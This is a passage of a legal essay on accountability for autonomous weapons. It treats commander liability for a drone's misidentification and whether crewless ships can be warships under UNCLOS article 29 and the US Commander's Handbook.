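Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a stretch of road for enemy troop carriers. Its software classifies a civilian minibus as a troop carrier and destroys it, killing the passengers. The legal result depends on what the commander knew at launch, so consider three versions of the facts:

- **Civilian road:** the commander knows that only refugees are using the road and that the drone will attack any vehicle of that size.
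- **Known fault:** the road carries mixed traffic, and the commander has read two reports of the drone mistaking minibuses for troop carriers.
- **Hidden fault:** the drone has passed realistic tests, scouts have seen only military traffic, and nobody has discovered the fault.

| Form of accountability | Civilian road | Known fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional war crime | Yes | Only if the commander was practically certain of the error | No |
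| War crime through recklessness | Yes, though intent is already present | Yes where the law accepts recklessness; doubtful at the International Criminal Court | No |
| Command responsibility | For a superior who failed to prevent or punish the commander's crime | The same, if the commander's recklessness was a crime | No |
| Military discipline | Relief of command and court-martial | Relief of command; a strong case for dereliction | A duty to explain; relief possible, conviction unlikely |
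| State responsibility | Yes | Yes, if the commander neglected feasible precautions | Disputed |

The known-fault version resembles Coco's hypothetical, in which a general ignores two earlier misidentifications and the weapon then destroys a school. Coco concludes that the general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator if recklessness is enough. Under the Rome Statute's default rule, the prosecution would have to prove much more than recklessness, and two earlier errors do not make a third certain. The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, so an American commander would be more likely to face a court-martial.

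Command responsibility applies in this example only because the commander who committed the crime has a superior. A brigade commander who should have known of the crime and did nothing may be liable.

The incentive Kwik describes arises if the commander received the two reports but did not open them. A war-crimes prosecutor could no longer easily prove that the commander was aware of the risk, and the case would become more like one in which the fault was hidden. At a court-martial, however, failing to open the reports could itself be dereliction of duty.

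If the fault was truly hidden, the state, like the commander, may have a defence, because the attack was a reasonable mistake. War torts would then help the passengers' families only if the violation depended on what the drone did, not on what the commander could have known.

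## Autonomous ships and the law of naval warfare

A ship's right to fight in wartime depends on its legal status, which depends partly on who commands and crews it. Navies are building ships that sail with nobody on board, so their lawyers have to decide whether people ashore can count as a commander and crew. Kraska thinks they can, and the Commander's Handbook has included the same position since 2022.

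### Why warship status matters

Governments once licensed private shipowners, known as privateers, to capture enemy vessels. The Paris Declaration of 1856 abolished the practice, and lawyers trace to it the rule that warships are the only vessels with belligerent rights. A warship may attack the enemy, stop and search merchant ships, capture them and enforce a blockade. A naval supply ship may not do any of these things, even though the navy owns it.

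A torpedo does not need warship status because it is a weapon that a warship uses. A navy can use a small drone boat in combat on the same basis. In the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo of the Stockton Center explain that the Navy must either designate a fighting craft as a warship or launch it from one, so that it acts as an extension of that warship.

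Status is therefore most important for a large vessel that leaves port alone. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (Schmitt and Goddard, 2017) describes the Sea Hunter, a 40-metre American trimaran that can track submarines on its own for three months at a time while a person supervises remotely. It could carry torpedoes, but under the plans at the time they would launch only on a human command.

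A sea drone's classification also matters in peacetime, because ships, unlike weapons, have a right of innocent passage through another state's territorial sea. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, adds that an attack on a warship may give its state a right of self-defence, whereas destroying a drone that counts only as a weapon would not do so by itself. Immunity from foreign jurisdiction is less of a problem, because it covers all government ships on non-commercial service.

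In December 2016 Chinese forces seized an American underwater drone about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The United States called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it five days later. The day after the seizure, Kraska and Pedrozo argued on the website Lawfare that it had violated the law of the sea. Schmitt and Goddard, who are more doubtful that such devices are ships, cite that post as a contrary view.

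### The article 29 test on a crewless vessel

Under article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces and bear external marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer whose name is on the service list must command it, and a crew under regular armed forces discipline must man it.

The Convention does not define "ship". Other treaties define it broadly. The main convention on pollution from ships, for example, covers a vessel "of any type whatsoever". In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* (2024), Takeo Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy who has also taught at the Stockton Center, finds that none of these definitions requires people on board. He concludes that a state may largely decide for itself which of its craft are ships. The marks are easy to supply, since a surface vessel can fly a naval ensign and an underwater one can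 have its flag painted on the hull.

Command is harder to assess because no treaty defines what it involves. Imura cites a study of American, Dutch, French and NATO doctrine which found that a commander need not make every decision or guide every action. An officer who steers a vessel by satellite link clearly commands it, and one who watches it and can overrule it probably does too. It is much less clear that an officer still commands a vessel that chooses its own course and targets after leaving port. The software cannot be the commander, because states commission only people.

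Most of the dispute is about the crew. The words "manned by a crew" suggest sailors on board, and in 1982 the drafters had little reason to imagine anything else. But the phrase also requires the crew to be under military discipline, and sailors at a console ashore can meet that requirement as well as sailors on board can.

### Kraska's reading and the Handbook

In *The 2022 Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations and Autonomous and Unmanned Warships* (2022), an essay for the Korea Institute for Maritime Strategy, Kraska argues that international law already lets crewless and autonomous warships navigate as other ships do and attack military objectives in wartime. He regards the recognition of these vessels as the most consequential change in the new Handbook. The change mattered because the Navy was planning a force of more than 500 ships, including nearly 100 crewless surface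 warships and more than 50 crewless submarines.

Section 2.2.1 of the official text, which the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) issues jointly with the Navy and the Coast Guard, repeats the article 29 definition and adds that there is "no requirement the commanding officer or crew be physically on board". Under section 2.3.5, the Navy may designate a crewless system as a United States Ship, and so as a warship, if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means". The same section makes all the Navy's crewless systems immune from foreign jurisdiction, whatever their size. Kraska also points to new text that gives crewless systems the right of innocent passage if they count as ships.

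Section 2.2.1.1 allows states to use warships, "manned or unmanned", to exercise belligerent rights. Kraska's summary of these rights includes attacks on military objectives. The section's list does not mention attack, but it covers rights "to engage in hostilities". Section 2.3.4 also includes surface warfare and urgent strikes among the uses of crewless systems.

Section 9.12 is devoted to autonomous weapon systems. It repeats the Pentagon's definitions and the requirement of appropriate human judgment, and explains that the law of war does not prohibit autonomy in weapons but applies the same general rules to them as to all weapons. It notes that the United States already uses weapons with autonomous functions, such as the Aegis ship defence system.

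The Stockton Center spent two years on this revision of the Handbook, reviewing all 12 chapters line by line with the fleets and the three services. Kraska argues that this makes the Handbook evidence of what a state does, and therefore more authoritative than a purely scholarly work. He is right that it commits the United States. But one state's manual cannot settle what a treaty means, especially if that state has not joined the treaty, although the United States accepts most of this one's rules as customary law. Kraska is also citing a text that his own department drafted. SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a commentary from a Beijing research group, makes a political version of this objection, accusing the Naval War College of defining disputed terms to American advantage.

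Kraska and Pedrozo discuss new technology at sea at greater length in their book *Disruptive Technology and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2022), including how to choose between overlapping bodies of law. Suppose a crewless warship stops a neutral tanker. The law of the sea affects where the warship may sail, the law of neutrality how it must treat the tanker, and prize law whether it may capture the tanker and its cargo. If the warship opens fire, the law of armed conflict applies as well. Even if its software can recognise a tanker, someone must still specify which of these rules apply.

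### Objections to a crewless warship

Schmitt and Goddard thought in 2017 that crewless systems were unlikely to qualify as warships, even if they were ships. In their view, states might still use these systems lawfully in peace and war, but not for everything a warship can do. They note, for example, that enforcing a blockade generally requires the right to capture ships, which belongs to warships.

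In Imura's view, vessels that a person operates or supervises pass the test in article 29, because the article concerns discipline, not where the crew is. He thinks vessels that act with no human involvement fail it, because commanders must be aware of the operations conducted under their command and may not be aware of what such a vessel does. He considers the law uncertain overall and would like states to settle it by agreement.

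*From technology to law* takes a stricter view. It accepts that a remote operator could be the commanding officer but holds that the crew must be physically present, so no fully crewless craft can be a warship. A few sailors on board to work the guns would be enough. But if an officer can command from ashore, it is hard to see why the sailors who carry out the orders cannot work there too.

The German lawyer Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg gives the best answer to it in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). He explains that privateers often hired criminals and that the Paris Declaration was meant to deny belligerent rights to such private crews. A 1907 treaty on turning merchant ships into warships, and later article 29, kept the emphasis on military discipline. On this account, a naval crew at a remote console presents none of the danger that the rule exists to prevent.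 The argument is strong for a vessel that people operate but weaker for one that operates itself, because a crew with nothing to decide has little conduct for military discipline to govern.

Experts still disagree about whether certain crewless systems should count as warships. Heintschel von Heinegg reports "considerable opposition" to the idea in the group updating the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of naval law by scholars. He and some others left that group, unhappy with its slow pace and the limits on changing the old rules, and wrote the Newport Manual.

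### State practice and the second Newport Manual

The Newport Manual also allows remote command and crewing. Its second edition, published in 2025, adds that a vessel operating "independently of human decision-making" may still have an officer in command and a crew, on another ship or ashore, as Kraska explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). Imura thought such a vessel failed the test. The manual is meant to restate existing law, but it is not independent support for Kraska's reading because Kraska, Pedrozo and Heintschel von Heinegg are among its authors.

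Few other states publish how they classify such craft, so their practice is harder to establish. *From technology to law* finds that Australia puts remote and autonomous systems under "naval vessels", a wider category than warships. Ukraine has used crewless boats more successfully than anyone else. In 2024 its MAGURA V5 drones reportedly sank a Russian corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship, and in 2025 boats of the same family reportedly shot down a helicopter and a fighter jet. Yet Ukraine calls them drones or weapons, and there is no public sign that it has registered any as a ship.

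The second edition of the Newport Manual classifies the remotely controlled, explosive-laden boats that both sides use in the Black Sea as weapons, not warships. *From technology to law* objects that article 29 makes no exception for vessels that are expendable or full of explosives. The objection has some force, but the classification is sensible because a boat built to blow itself up against a hull resembles a torpedo more than a frigate, and neither side has claimed otherwise. The classification also means that the most heavily used crewless craft of recent years provide almost no evidence for Kraska's view of warships. That view has clear American support and a plausible historical argument behind it, but few states yet follow it in practice.

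Allies in a joint operation may also disagree about the law. Defense One (2023) noted that the United States and Canada, whose warships had just sailed through the Taiwan Strait together, differ on parts of the law of the sea and of naval warfare. If one partner's crewless ship stops a merchant vessel, another partner may doubt that the stop was lawful.

### Does the sea suit autonomous targeting?

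A lawful warship's attacks must still comply with the rules of distinction, precautions and proportionality. Kraska argues in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea in the New Era* (2025) that all three are looser at sea. The article is mainly about Chinese missiles and mentions AI and autonomous warships only in passing, so readers have to infer its implications for autonomous targeting.

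Kraska starts from the premise that navies fight platforms such as ships, submarines and aircraft, while armies also fight individuals. Fewer civilians live or travel near naval targets. He notes that the First Additional Protocol largely excludes purely naval combat from its rules on attack. It requires all "feasible" precautions on land but only "reasonable" ones at sea, such as giving a radio warning or breaking off an attack when fishing boats appear. Kraska admits that people question whether the two words differ in meaning. According to the Red Cross commentary he quotes, the naval standard is only slightly less demanding.

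The largest difference is in proportionality. In Kraska's view, an attacker must consider civilians near the target ship but not those aboard it. He illustrates this with the *Wilhelm Gustloff*, an armed German transport that a Soviet submarine sank in January 1945. Nearly 10,000 people were on board, including at least 4,000 children, and more than 9,000 died. Kraska considers the ship a lawful target because it carried anti-aircraft guns and about 1,000 naval personnel.

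If that is the law, an autonomous weapon is much easier to build, because the software has to identify the ship and check the surrounding water but need not estimate who is below deck. A warship is also large, with a recognisable shape and sound, and in the open ocean there may be nothing else for miles. This supports the suggestion by Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, that autonomous weapons may work better there than in close ground combat.

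Kraska's evidence for the proportionality rule is not conclusive, however. He points out that nobody tried the Soviet captain, but a victorious state's failure to prosecute its own officer is weak evidence of the law. He also relies on Germany's justification for sinking the liner *Lusitania* in 1915, which was the attacker's own defence. The San Remo Manual forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian casualties and does not expressly exclude people on board. Kraska replies that its drafters had only passenger ships in mind. A navy that programs its weapons on his reading takes a side in this dispute, and a mistaken classification could kill thousands at once.

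Kraska, following the American position, accepts attacks on ships that sustain the enemy's war effort, including some commercial shipping. This looser rule on targets makes the software's task harder, because a frigate can be recognised by its appearance but a tanker whose cargo pays for the war looks like any other tanker. Under the Handbook, a merchant ship may become a target by resisting search, sailing in an enemy convoy or carrying more weapons than it needs against pirates. To apply these tests, the attacker has to interpret a ship's conduct and circumstances as well as identify its type.

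Some ships may not be attacked, including hospital ships and small coastal fishing boats that keep to their innocent work. An enemy warship may also surrender, which its crew might signal by hauling down the flag, stopping the engines or taking to the lifeboats. The weapon, or someone supervising it, must detect the surrender and stop the attack. Afterwards the attacker must search for survivors as far as military circumstances permit. A vessel with no crew could hardly take hundreds of people aboard, but it might report their position, as the Handbook allows submarines to do when a rescue would put the submarine in too much danger.

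Naval mines are a useful precedent because they have attacked ships without a further human decision for more than a century. The law controls them mainly through limits that people set beforehand. According to the Handbook, navies must record where they lay mines and may not mine areas of indefinite extent. A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after its users lose control of it. *From technology to law* proposes a similar one-hour limit for crewless sea drones that lose contact with their operators. Such limits on area and time would suit an autonomous vessel hunting warships in the open ocean, but would do little to help one that has to judge merchant ships in a crowded strait.

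### A commissioned officer in command

If only warships may fight, and a warship must have a commissioned officer in command, then a navy cannot lawfully send out a crewless warship without putting a particular officer in charge of it. The naval rule would therefore ensure in advance that there is an accountable commander, as Kraska's 2021 argument requires. This connection is an inference from his two positions, and he does not make it in his 2022 essay.

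Article 29 does not cover craft that count as weapons, such as the explosive boats in the Black Sea. The Handbook fills this gap for American forces by requiring military commanders and personnel to direct and carry out any exercise of belligerent rights from any platform, "manned or unmanned and however classified" (section 2.2.1.1). Other navies may have no equivalent rule.

Naming an officer also does not settle how much that officer must know or control. Imura holds commanders responsible at least for the decision to deploy a crewless system, which is close to Kraska's view. Beyond that, he finds it unclear whether responsibility lies with the tactical commander who launched it, the higher commander who assigned it, or whoever brought the design into the fleet. Only the first of these is likely to be the commanding officer under article 29. A further complication, described in Lawfare,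 is that a civilian mariner may ride aboard a military drone ship and be able to override its orders. If the mariner does so and the ship then causes unlawful harm, the officer ashore was in command but did not make the decision to override.
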